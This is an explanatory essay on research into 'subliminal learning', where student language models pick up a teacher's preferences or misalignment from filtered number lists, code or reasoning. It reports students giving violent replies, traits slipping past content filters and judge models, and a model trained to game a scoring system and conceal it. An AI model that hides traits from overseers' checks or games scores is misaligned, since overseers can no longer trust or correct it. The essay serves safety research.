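A language model can acquire a trait from data that has no connection with that trait, whereas a scowl or a choice of partner has some connection with the attitude behind it, even when an observer misreads the cue. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained one model on lists of numbers from another that favoured owls, and the trained model began to name owls as its favourite animal. The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

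The word "subliminal" is a little misleading here. Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025) points out that psychologists use it for something that people could normally interpret but do not consciously perceive. In this case people can see the numbers, but they find nothing about owls in them even after studying them closely.

### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues started with a base model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They made the teacher by telling this model that it loved owls. They did this in the system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the user's message. They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026) gives an example in which the list is 693, 738, 556 and the teacher adds 347 and 982.

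The researchers then discarded every answer that did not fit a strict format, so that no words could remain. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) followed the same design with smaller models in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They kept only answers made up of positive whole numbers below 1,000, with the same separator throughout, and collected 30,000 such answers from each teacher.

The student began as another copy of the base model, without the owl prompt. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned it on the filtered lists, then asked it about its favourite animal in many ways.

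Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. The owl student also named owls more often than the base model did before fine-tuning. The control student is the more useful comparison because training on thousands of number lists might by itself change how a model answers other questions.

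It is less clear that the student prefers owls in any fuller sense. In the comments under Cloud and colleagues' post, a reader who repeated the experiment reported that the student also became more likely to say "owl" when asked for its *least* favourite animal, doing so about 1 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.0005 per cent for the base model. The student also said "owl" more often when asked for any three-letter word. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the word itself more likely, whether or not it also changed anything like a preference.

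### Which traits transfer

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with several other animals and with trees. Hadley and Gultepe found it in two other base models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After training on numbers from a prompted teacher, the Llama students named the teacher's animal almost every time.

Not every preference transfers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested preferences for 16 animals. Students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did not acquire a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. A preference for peacocks transferred after ten passes through the training data but not after two, so some failures may have occurred only because training was too short.

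In replies to readers, Cloud's team said they had failed to transfer "wealth seeking behavior". They also said that a student of an owl-loving teacher might come to like other birds more too. With Qwen2.5-7B, they had more success when they put a few numbers before the question about animals, which made it look more like the training data. They doubted that a student could learn something as exact as a long password this way. The method may be better at shifting a model towards answers it could already give than at teaching it new facts.

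A favourite animal is a simple, harmless trait, so Cloud and colleagues also tested a harmful one. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code also made it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call such a model misaligned, meaning its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend. Cloud's team used a misaligned model as a teacher and had it produce number lists. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and anything in the wrong format, but students trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful answers.

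Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from one student model's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband. Another reply proposed ending suffering by "eliminating humanity". A general tendency to write one particular word could explain some of the owl results, but it can't easily explain answers like these.

### Code and written reasoning

Developers rarely train models on lists of random numbers, but they do train them on other models' code and reasoning, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with both. When a teacher with a favourite animal or tree wrote code instead of numbers, its student again acquired the preference, even though the researchers had removed any reference to it.

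In the reasoning version, a misaligned teacher model solved mathematics problems and wrote out its working, known as a chain of thought. The researchers kept only the chains of thought that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on them became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

This version is closer to how companies train models, but the numbers provide cleaner evidence. A filter might miss a slightly callous tone in the wording and emphasis of a page of reasoning. A list of numbers below 1,000 has far less room for such subtle cues.

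### Looking for a hidden clue

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed some clue to the traits in the number lists. They read many examples themselves and found no sign of the traits. Language models they prompted to classify the data could not reliably detect the traits either.

Another test put the data in a model's prompt instead of training on it. Models can often learn a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. If the lists contained a visible link between certain numbers and owls, a model that saw enough of them might begin to favour owls. In-context learning did not reliably reveal the traits, so the data that changed a student through training seemed to have little effect on a model that only read it.

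Despite these failures, the lists could still contain a meaningful clue, because a link too faint to notice in a prompt might add up over thousands of training examples. For example, an owl-loving model might choose certain numbers slightly more often because of some association in human writing. But Hadley and Gultepe report that shuffling the numbers within each answer removed the effect in the original research. Shuffling does not change how often each number appears, so the student cannot have learned the trait from those frequencies alone.

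### Changing the base model

Cloud and colleagues tested whether the trait transfers when the teacher and student have different base models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small version of GPT-4.1, transferred the trait to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. This suggests that the numbers don't have a general association with owls, because any capable student should be able to learn one.

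One reader suggested that the two models might process numbers differently. A program called a tokenizer splits text into fragments before a model processes it, and Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits nearly all numbers into single digits. But traits also failed to transfer between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which all use the same tokenizer, so a difference in tokenizers cannot be the whole explanation.

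GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved set of weights. This exception supports their explanation, since it suggests that transfer depends on a common starting point rather than the name of the finished model. However, the researchers tested some combinations of models in as few as five runs, each with a different animal, so they could have missed weak transfer between unrelated models.

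The Nature article states the condition a little more broadly, as base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". *Subliminal learning across models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how traits can also pass between unrelated models if the data is open-ended text. One commenter on the post argues that such text contains subtle but meaningful associations, such as one between gold and Catholicism, which another model might well detect. If so, the process differs from the one in the number experiments.

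### Learning digits from noise

Language is full of associations, so Cloud and colleagues also ran an experiment without language, using a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with different random starting weights.

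The network takes an image and produces 13 numbers. Ten of these outputs correspond to the digits 0 to 9, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest output. The other three have no assigned meaning. All 13 depend on the same two hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the image and the outputs.

Kitkana and Arora trained the teacher on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, using only its ten digit outputs. Its three extra outputs also changed, because training altered the hidden layers that feed them. They then trained a student, which started from the same random weights as the teacher, to match only those three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. The student's training data therefore included no handwritten digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

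The student then recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, with individual runs ranging from 26 to 76 per cent. Guessing would get about 10 per cent right.

An older experiment had a somewhat similar result. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues trained a student to match a teacher's outputs on every digit except 3. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 996 after the researchers raised its output for 3 by a constant. But unlike the student trained on noise, this one saw other digits and learned from the teacher's outputs how strongly each resembled a 3.

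Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, tested which of the shared starting weights matter. When they gave the student new random weights for its digit outputs, it did no better than chance. Training on the extra outputs never adjusts those weights, so they are useful only if they already fit the hidden layers that the student learns to copy. With new random weights in its hidden layers, the student was less accurate but could still learn if the network had enough extra outputs. In this small network, the teacher and student need compatible output layers but not identical weights throughout.

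### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about gradient descent that helps explain these results. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss, a measure of error.

Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small step to improve at some task. The student then takes one sufficiently small step to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The theorem states that the student's step also improves it at the teacher's task, unless the two steps are at right angles, in which case the student's performance on that task doesn't change to first order.

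The derivation is short if we ignore terms that become negligible when the steps are small. Let Δ (delta) be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared start. Let J be the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, a table showing how much each output on the student's training inputs changes when each weight changes. At the start, the gap between the two networks is:

teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ JΔ

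The student's loss is half the sum of the squared gaps. One step of gradient descent with step size η (eta) then changes the student's weights by:

student's step = ηJᵀ × (teacher's outputs − student's outputs) ≈ ηJᵀJΔ

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes, which means multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. A positive inner product means that the changes point in broadly the same direction:

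Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η(JΔ) · (JΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The last expression is a sum of squares multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if JΔ is zero, which means the teacher's training did not affect the outputs the student imitates.

The teacher's own step gives the link to its task. If L is the loss on that task, ∇L is its gradient and ε (epsilon) is the teacher's step size, then Δ = −ε∇L. The student's step therefore changes its loss on the same task by about:

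∇L · ηJᵀJΔ = −(η ÷ ε)‖JΔ‖² ≤ 0

The student's performance on the task improves or stays the same, even though the student isn't trained on it. The argument doesn't depend on what the training inputs mean, so they could be number lists or random noise.

### An example with two weights

In a simple example, a network has only two weights, (w₁, w₂), and its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher's weights started at (0, 0) and are now (1, 0). The input (1, 0) tests for the trait, and the teacher's output for it is 1. The student trains with a step size of 0.1 on only the input (1, 1), for which the teacher's output is also 1.

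A student that starts at (0, 0) outputs 0 for the training input, which is 1 too low. Its step is 0.1 × 1 × (1, 1), so it moves to (0.1, 0.1). Its trait output rises from 0 to 0.1, towards the teacher's 1.

A student that starts at (0, 5) outputs 5 for the training input, which is 4 too high. Its step is 0.1 × (−4) × (1, 1), so it moves to (−0.4, 4.6). Its trait output falls from 0 to −0.4, further from the teacher's.

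| Student's starting weights | Output for training input, before and after one step | Trait output, before and after one step | Trait output after many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), same as the teacher's | 0 → 0.2 | 0 → 0.1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 5) | 5 → 4.2 | 0 → −0.4 | −2 |

With enough steps, both students learn to imitate the teacher perfectly on the training input. The student that started with the same weights as the teacher differs from it only in what the teacher has since learned, so imitating the teacher gives that student some of the trait. The other student started with different weights, and its outputs are too high for a reason unrelated to the teacher's training. It corrects the error by lowering both of its weights, including the one that controls the trait.

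A student that starts out identical to the teacher may still not acquire everything the teacher learned. For the input (1, −2), the teacher's output is 1, but the first student's output moves away from it, from 0 to −0.1, after one step. The theorem covers only the task on which the teacher trained, not the other changes that training made to its behaviour.

### What the theorem leaves out

In practice, students train for thousands of steps, and J changes as their weights change. Zhang and Chen (2026) stress in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the theorem guarantees only the first step. In their digit experiments, students did better as the teacher's weights moved further from the shared starting weights, but only up to a point, after which they did worse.

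To study longer training, Kitkana and Arora compared two directions at each step: the one that would best imitate the teacher's extra outputs and the one that would best improve digit recognition. Their inner product was positive on 78 per cent of steps, but they were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction). When the researchers removed this slight agreement from each step, the students matched the extra outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell from 55 to 10 per cent. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the mathematics to a teacher that takes many steps. They find that part of the student's update still helps with the teacher's task, although other training examples can interfere.

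The theorem also assumes that the student receives the teacher's exact outputs, but the students in the number experiments received only the numbers the teacher produced, not the probabilities behind them. Suppose that loving owls makes the teacher produce 347 at a certain point in a list 3 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. A student would need many lists to distinguish this difference from chance. Filtering is another gap between the theorem and the experiments, because a filter could in principle remove the answers that would have moved the student towards the teacher.

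The theorem also does not directly apply to the main owl teacher, which got its preference from a prompt. Its weights were identical to the student's, so Δ was zero. Cloud and colleagues report that animal preferences transfer from teachers whose weights were changed by fine-tuning too, but those experiments still differ from the theorem's setting because they involve many training steps, sampled text and filtering. Later research has looked for what carries the trait in language models themselves.

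The theorem also does not determine how large the effect will be. One reader of Cloud and colleagues' post objected that a student could satisfy the theorem while barely moving towards the trait, so nobody could have predicted the owl result from it. One of the researchers agreed that the theorem alone would not have led them to expect their results, but argued that it was still informative because it ruled out movement in the opposite direction. Imitating a teacher on one kind of input might otherwise have made the student less like the teacher on another.

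## What carries a trait from one language model to another

The theorem about gradient descent doesn't cover a teacher that got its preference from a prompt, so several groups in 2026 looked for another explanation in the data, the models' internal calculations and the training method. They broadly agree that the prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and that the student adjusts its weights to write similar ones. They disagree about what the student learns in doing so and which kinds of training make it happen.

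### Recovering the prompt from the numbers

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, treat the owl experiment as a case of context distillation, which means training a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Suppose we take the base model, give it some prompt *s*, and measure how badly it predicts the teacher's number lists. On average:

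loss with prompt *s* = constant + KL(predictions with the teacher's prompt ‖ predictions with *s*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of predictions is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets are identical, so no prompt can fit the lists better than the one that produced them. A model told "You love owls" should predict an owl teacher's numbers better than one told "You love cats", even if nobody can see why.

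Real datasets are limited and filtered, so Hu and his co-authors tested whether the prompt could be found in practice. They first put a sequence of 128 artificial "words", each a list of numbers, where a prompt would go, and fitted them to the teacher's data. They then asked the model to repeat its system prompt in ordinary language, and kept the sentences that best predicted the data. They used Qwen2.5-7B and teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal.

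Asking a model to read the lists had failed, but this method works because it compares the probabilities that the same model assigns to the numbers under different prompts.

Students based on two Llama 3 models barely changed after training on their teachers' numbers, but Hu and colleagues could still use the method to recover prompts naming the animal from those numbers. When they trained only the embedding matrix, the part of a model that turns each word fragment into a list of numbers, the Llama students did acquire the preference. A student's failure to pick up a trait is therefore poor evidence that the trait is absent from the data.

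Other researchers have asked which numbers carry the trait. According to Blank and colleagues, Zur and colleagues proposed that some numbers are "entangled" with animals, so that making a model more likely to say "owl" also makes it more likely to write a particular number. Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the trait still passed when they trained only on numbers that were not entangled. They traced most of the signal to a small set of places in the lists where teachers with different favourite animals would have continued the list differently.

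In very small models, part of the signal is how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies, each independent of the ones before it. Training on these lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in three versions of Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, but only 5 to 36 per cent in four larger OLMo models. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the numbers removed the effect even though it left their frequencies unchanged, so frequencies probably matter less in the models that companies use.

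### One direction in the teacher's activations

As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations at each layer. A steering vector is a fixed list that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. To make one for cats, Blank and her co-authors recorded a model's activations just before it continued number lists, first with a prompt saying that it loved cats and then with a neutral prompt. The vector was the average difference between the two sets of activations. They did this with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B.

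If this vector carries the preference, a teacher with the vector should pass the preference on without the cat prompt, and removing the vector should stop the prompt from having this effect. Numbers from a teacher with the vector and no cat prompt did give students the preference. When the teacher had the cat prompt but the vector was removed from its activations, its numbers gave students almost no preference.

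Training shifted the students' activations in a direction close to the teacher's vector. Adding this shift to the untrained model made it express the trait more often, and undoing it in the trained student removed more than half of the trait. The researchers call the direction "largely" necessary and sufficient, and they accept that it does not explain the whole effect. They also used different layers and strengths for different tests, which made positive results more likely.

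The account also predicts which preferences will pass to students. Across 16 animals, the more easily a vector made the untrained Qwen model name an animal, the more often students named that animal after training (a correlation of 0.75). Students never came to prefer raccoons or three other animals, and the vectors for those four had no effect.

Students also learned random vectors with no recognisable meaning. A student seems to copy whatever shift its teacher had, and it comes to favour cats only if that shift represents cats inside the model. This would explain how meaningless data can pass on a trait such as favouring cats. The cat vector makes a model talk about cats when the subject allows, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, and those changes remain after filtering removes all talk of cats.

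### Accidents in the weights

A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or the link between cats and certain numbers might be an accident of the model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe reasoned that adding random noise to the weights should weaken a meaningful link but create more accidental ones. They added noise to Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, about as much as they could without stopping the models from following instructions, and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

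The result supports the idea that accidents carry the trait, but the noise might also have made the models easier to change in general. Hadley and Gultepe tested only a few animals and acknowledge that they have not proved the noise was the cause. A stricter test would give the teacher and the student different noise, so that they no longer shared the same accidents. If accidents carry the trait, transfer should then weaken.

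So far this is compatible with the steering-vector account, in which the vector's effects on number lists are also specific to one model. The conflict is over what students learn. Hadley and Gultepe compared students of teachers given a cat prompt with students of teachers given a cat vector. Students of the teachers given the vector learned a clear copy of it, at the same layer where the researchers had added it to the teacher. Students of prompted teachers had no such copy, although they favoured cats at least as strongly. The researchers then froze the model and trained only a single vector on the prompted teachers' numbers, but this did not reliably pass on the preference.

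The two teams may have been looking for different things. Blank and her co-authors measured how a love of cats changes a model that is about to write numbers. Hadley and Gultepe measured how a request to talk about cats differs from requests to talk about other animals. A student could imitate the first pattern but not the second. That would not explain why training a single vector failed, but it may have failed because the vector acted at only one layer, whereas some of the successful tests added a vector at every layer. The teams also used different base models. Someone needs to run both analyses on the same students.

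### Is the effect a product of cheap fine-tuning?

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each table of weights *W*:

new weights = *W* + (α ÷ *r*)*BA*

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. *B* has 4,000 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,000 columns, where *r* is the rank. The factor α scales the correction. At rank 8, *B* and *A* together contain 64,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many as *W*. The correction can therefore change the model in only a few directions.

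Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5-7B students at many LoRA ranks. Students of teachers with a preference for cats named cats 39 per cent of the time at rank 8 but only 1 per cent at rank 256. For owls, the rate was highest at rank 64, at 21 per cent. Very low and very high ranks transferred the preferences poorly, and full fine-tuning did not transfer them at all. Blank and her co-authors also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

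Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the conclusion. Different ranks work best with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and the earlier team had used one rate for all ranks. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the weakness at low ranks disappeared. Trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, students named cats 87 per cent of the time at rank 1 and 3 per cent with full fine-tuning.

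LoRA makes a large difference, but other ways of restricting a student have a similar effect. Rank-256 students barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists. With a penalty for large changes, they acquired it about as strongly as rank-8 students, or more strongly. More lists also helped, as long as they weren't repeats. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more lists than rank-2 LoRA.

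Feng and colleagues suggest that restriction pushes students towards simpler solutions. A student that can change everything can fit the quirks of each list separately, while a restricted student needs one small change that improves its predictions for thousands of lists at once. Shifting towards the teacher's preference may be such a change. This is still a hypothesis, and the researchers expect the best amount of restriction to depend on how complex the trait is.

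The teams also disagree about the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Most language-model training uses an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Blank and her co-authors found that plain gradient descent did not pass on the trait, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the rest. Other teams did pass on the trait with plain gradient descent.

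| Researchers | Did the trait pass under full fine-tuning? | Did it pass with plain gradient descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | No | No |
| Nief and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Barely, unless there was far more data | Yes, with more data |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes, in a very small model | Yes |

LoRA is therefore one condition that strengthens the effect, but transfer can happen without it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what role it played in the original GPT-4.1 experiments, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

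Differences in training may also explain some contradictory results. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time, while Nief and his co-authors found almost no effect in the same model. The first team used 30,000 lists, and the second used 10,000.

The results from the small Pythia models also weaken the rule that teacher and student must share a base model, although sharing one still makes transfer far stronger. When the two shared a base model, 97 per cent of students favoured the animal more than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on text in a different order, 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point.

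### A preference that depends on the prompt

Nief and his co-authors also found that the students' preference for cats depended heavily on the system prompt. Qwen models normally receive a short system prompt that introduces them as Qwen, and it was present throughout the students' training. Rank-8 students named cats 39 per cent of the time with this prompt, 3 per cent without it, and 1 per cent when the prompt called them ChatGPT. Switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

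Without a system prompt in training, the effect could become tied to the formatting marks that surround every message. The student may therefore acquire something closer to a response to familiar surrounding text than a general liking for cats. The usual test, which asks for a favourite animal in one word, can also miss a preference. Feng and his co-authors found that many students answered "Qwen" to this question but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers.

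### Related traits and new skills

Most experiments check only whether the student acquires the teacher's own trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed the probability of each of 30 possible answers in a category, such as colours or cities. They tested five model families, always with a teacher and student from the same base model.

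In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, often a closely related one. With a teacher whose favourite was emerald, for example, "green" could gain more than "emerald". But transfer was not random, because the teacher's favourite gained the most in about 25 per cent of cases, compared with the 3 per cent expected if all 30 answers had an equal chance.

For example, one student had a teacher with a strong preference for vermilion. Early in training, red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion all became more likely answers by similar amounts. By the end, "red" was typically about 50,000 times as likely as in a control student and "scarlet" about 500 times, but "vermilion" only 1.2 times. The student had first shifted towards reds in general, then towards red itself, a more familiar colour than vermilion. The multiples are so large partly because these answers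 can start out extremely unlikely.

Zhao and Zhong also tested what predicts these spillovers. In 12 experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, they took the direction that each trait prompt produced in the teacher's activations and added it to those of the untrained model. The answers this made more likely also tended to become more likely through training, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81. Measures based on entangled numbers were much worse predictors. This supports the steering-vector account, although the evidence is only correlational.

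Hadley and Gultepe compare the teacher to a random network, in which a prompt about tigers and one about lions need not produce similar numbers. This comparison is limited, because traits that changed the teacher's numbers in similar ways also tended to spill over into each other. The link between a colour and a number may well be accidental, but similar colours share many of the same accidental links because the model represents them in similar ways.

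Skills can also pass from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in words with 97.6 per cent accuracy, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student became better at counting letters but remained far less accurate than its teacher. Such results depend on how researchers set up the training.

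### The topic may pass without the liking

A student model may talk about cats more often without acquiring its teacher's attitude to them. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attitude is passed on by comparing teachers that loved something with teachers that hated it. Their base model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both text and images.

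With cats, the students mostly picked up the topic rather than their teachers' attitude towards it. When asked what animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named cats 42 per cent of the time and students of cat-hating teachers 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. When asked what animal they hated, one of the three students of cat-hating teachers named cats 60 per cent of the time, but the other two almost never did.

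The result was different for crimson, which students named as their favourite colour 65 per cent of the time if their teacher loved it and 3 per cent if their teacher hated it. So a teacher's evaluation sometimes passes to its students, but researchers cannot tell whether it has if they test only teachers with a favourite.

The students had trained only on numbers, but they also processed images differently. Of 56 students, 53 represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like pictures of their teacher's trait. Amjith and colleagues then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a student that had the cat trait, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat about nine percentage points more often. Students with a favourite colour or art style had almost no such effect on the pictures.

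Much of the shift came from a constant change in the student's activations. Adding this change to the original model made it represent images as more like the trait and made the generator draw more cats. These students learned from teachers that were prompted to have the trait, so the result favours the steering-vector account over Hadley and Gultepe's finding, although it again comes from a different model.

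The team could also identify a student's trait from its weights alone. They scored 12,688 English words by how strongly the LoRA correction pushed the model towards each one. The trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For students of cat-loving teachers, the top word was "kitten".

### When the content has a meaning

Number lists are an extreme case because most training data has meaning. Hu and his co-authors note that traits can pass between different base models when the prompts cover a broad range of meanings. A student model can also learn a trait from what its examples imply, without any hidden signal.

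The clearest example is emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that Betley and colleagues found after narrow training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for help with code with insecure code and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. The same kind of code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not enough. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the character of someone who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

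Anyone who read those examples could have seen that the code was bad, though few would have predicted how far the effects would spread. A reader would see nothing wrong with the number lists.

The two effects may also need different remedies. Feng and his co-authors cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who kept a model's misbehaviour narrow by penalising the model for departing from the original model's answers. In the number experiments, however, penalties for changing the weights made the hidden trait pass more strongly. A developer who used such penalties to contain one problem could make the other worse.

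Meaningful examples can spread good behaviour too. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which Claude itself had to act in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Stories about AIs that behaved well also helped, as did documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on situations like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits. The examples less like the test had the broader effect, perhaps because they gave reasons and described a character, both of which Claude could draw on in other situations.

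## What the human evidence helps explain about language models

The closest human comparison for a language model depends on the kind of data that carries the trait. When the data is a list of numbers, the teacher model chooses each number from many options, and the student model learns from those choices without being given reasons for them, much as observers in the sharing game saw which player the demonstrator chose.

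The learning rules have a similar form too. In value shaping, a demonstrator's choice changes the observer's estimate by κ(*A* − *Q*). When a student trains on a number list, each step pushes its score for every possible next number by an amount proportional to:

*A* − *p*

Here *A* is 1 for the number the teacher wrote and 0 for every other number, and *p* is the probability the student gave that number beforehand. The observers' rule had a second part, learning from outcomes, which limited the bias in the sharing game. The student has no equivalent, because no feedback shows whether 347 was a good number to write. Without outcomes, an observer's estimate would settle at the demonstrator's choice rate.

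This similarity is mathematical, and nobody has tested whether it goes deeper. It also doesn't explain why training a model on numbers changes its answers about owls. Observers could extend a preference from players to a group because the players wore the group's colours, whereas a student model's preference spreads from numbers to animals because the same weights produce its output about both.

Body language is a better parallel when the teacher writes ordinary text. An answer about tax returns can be warm or curt, as a greeting can, and a student model with a different base model might pick up on this. Traits have passed between different models through such text even though a judge model had checked it, as Feng and colleagues describe. The judge was told which preference to look for and to flag even subtle signs of it.

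In the television research, the bias appeared only when the researchers averaged ratings of many clips, so a judge that inspects a model's answers one at a time could miss a similar bias. Researchers could instead have raters score thousands of answers for warmth towards the target, without telling them which came from the teacher and which from a neutral model, and then compare the averages. If the averages differed, the trait would probably be passing through tone.

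### Checking the content can miss the attitude

Transcripts of the television scenes showed no reliable bias, but silent clips of such scenes shifted viewers' attitudes. Filtered number lists passed a love of owls from one language model to another, although they contained no words. In both cases, a check of the explicit content would have missed material that still had an effect. Experiments have tested this directly for language models, but the human evidence is weaker because the transcript comparison was so small.

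In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student model trains on its own answers instead of a teacher's text. A judge model with a favourite animal scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The study found a shift towards the judge's favourite in 17 of its comparisons. Six of these used number lists, which could not contain any letters of the animal's name.

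The judge's scores can pass on a trait even if the judge never sees an animal mentioned. Suppose a student slightly fonder of owls would write certain number lists a little more often. If the judge scores those lists a little higher, rewarding them also makes the student fonder of owls. A developer who inspected the training text would find only the student's own writing. The human equivalent might be a father who never states an opinion but smiles slightly more at some of his daughter's remarks. The body-language experiments did not test this, since their observers watched other people being treated well or badly.

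A more informative check is to expose one learner to the material and compare it with another that saw something neutral, as the television researchers did with their viewers. This is easier with models because a developer can train two copies of the same student, but a negative result would still be weak evidence.

### Asking the learner is not enough

Observers in the sharing game came to prefer the demonstrator's favourite group, but attributed their preference to the group's generosity. A student model trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers will express a preference for owls. The owl experiments did not test whether students could identify where that preference came from, so the idea that they would get the source wrong, as the observers did, is only a suggestion. Researchers have studied the simpler question of whether a fine-tuned model can describe the disposition it has acquired.

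Some models can describe traits they acquired through fine-tuning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to make risky decisions called themselves "risk-seeking" when asked. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code can state that its code is insecure. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings moved back after further training corrected their behaviour. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models that became misaligned through training on code than in those trained on trivia.

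A language model may need only a very small change to become able to describe the dispositions it has acquired. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced this ability with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, and a single steering vector reproduced nearly all of the effect. But the ability was specific to the kind of task, so a model that describes one acquired disposition accurately may miss another.

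Other experiments found that models usually fail to report what they have learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, implanted known behaviours in Qwen3 models of three sizes. When asked about themselves, the models described these behaviours less than 10 per cent of the time, and larger models did no better. The researchers then trained an additional LoRA correction to make models report their learned behaviours. With this correction, accuracy on behaviours not used in its training rose to 38 per cent in the smallest model and 77 per cent in the largest.

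They also tried the method on a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in an automatic scoring system and to conceal this. Its answers revealed 2 of its 52 learned behaviours without the correction and 16 with it. They never mentioned the behaviours' shared aim of getting high scores.

Training can make models follow a rule more often while making them worse at reporting it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, while the score for reporting the rule when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

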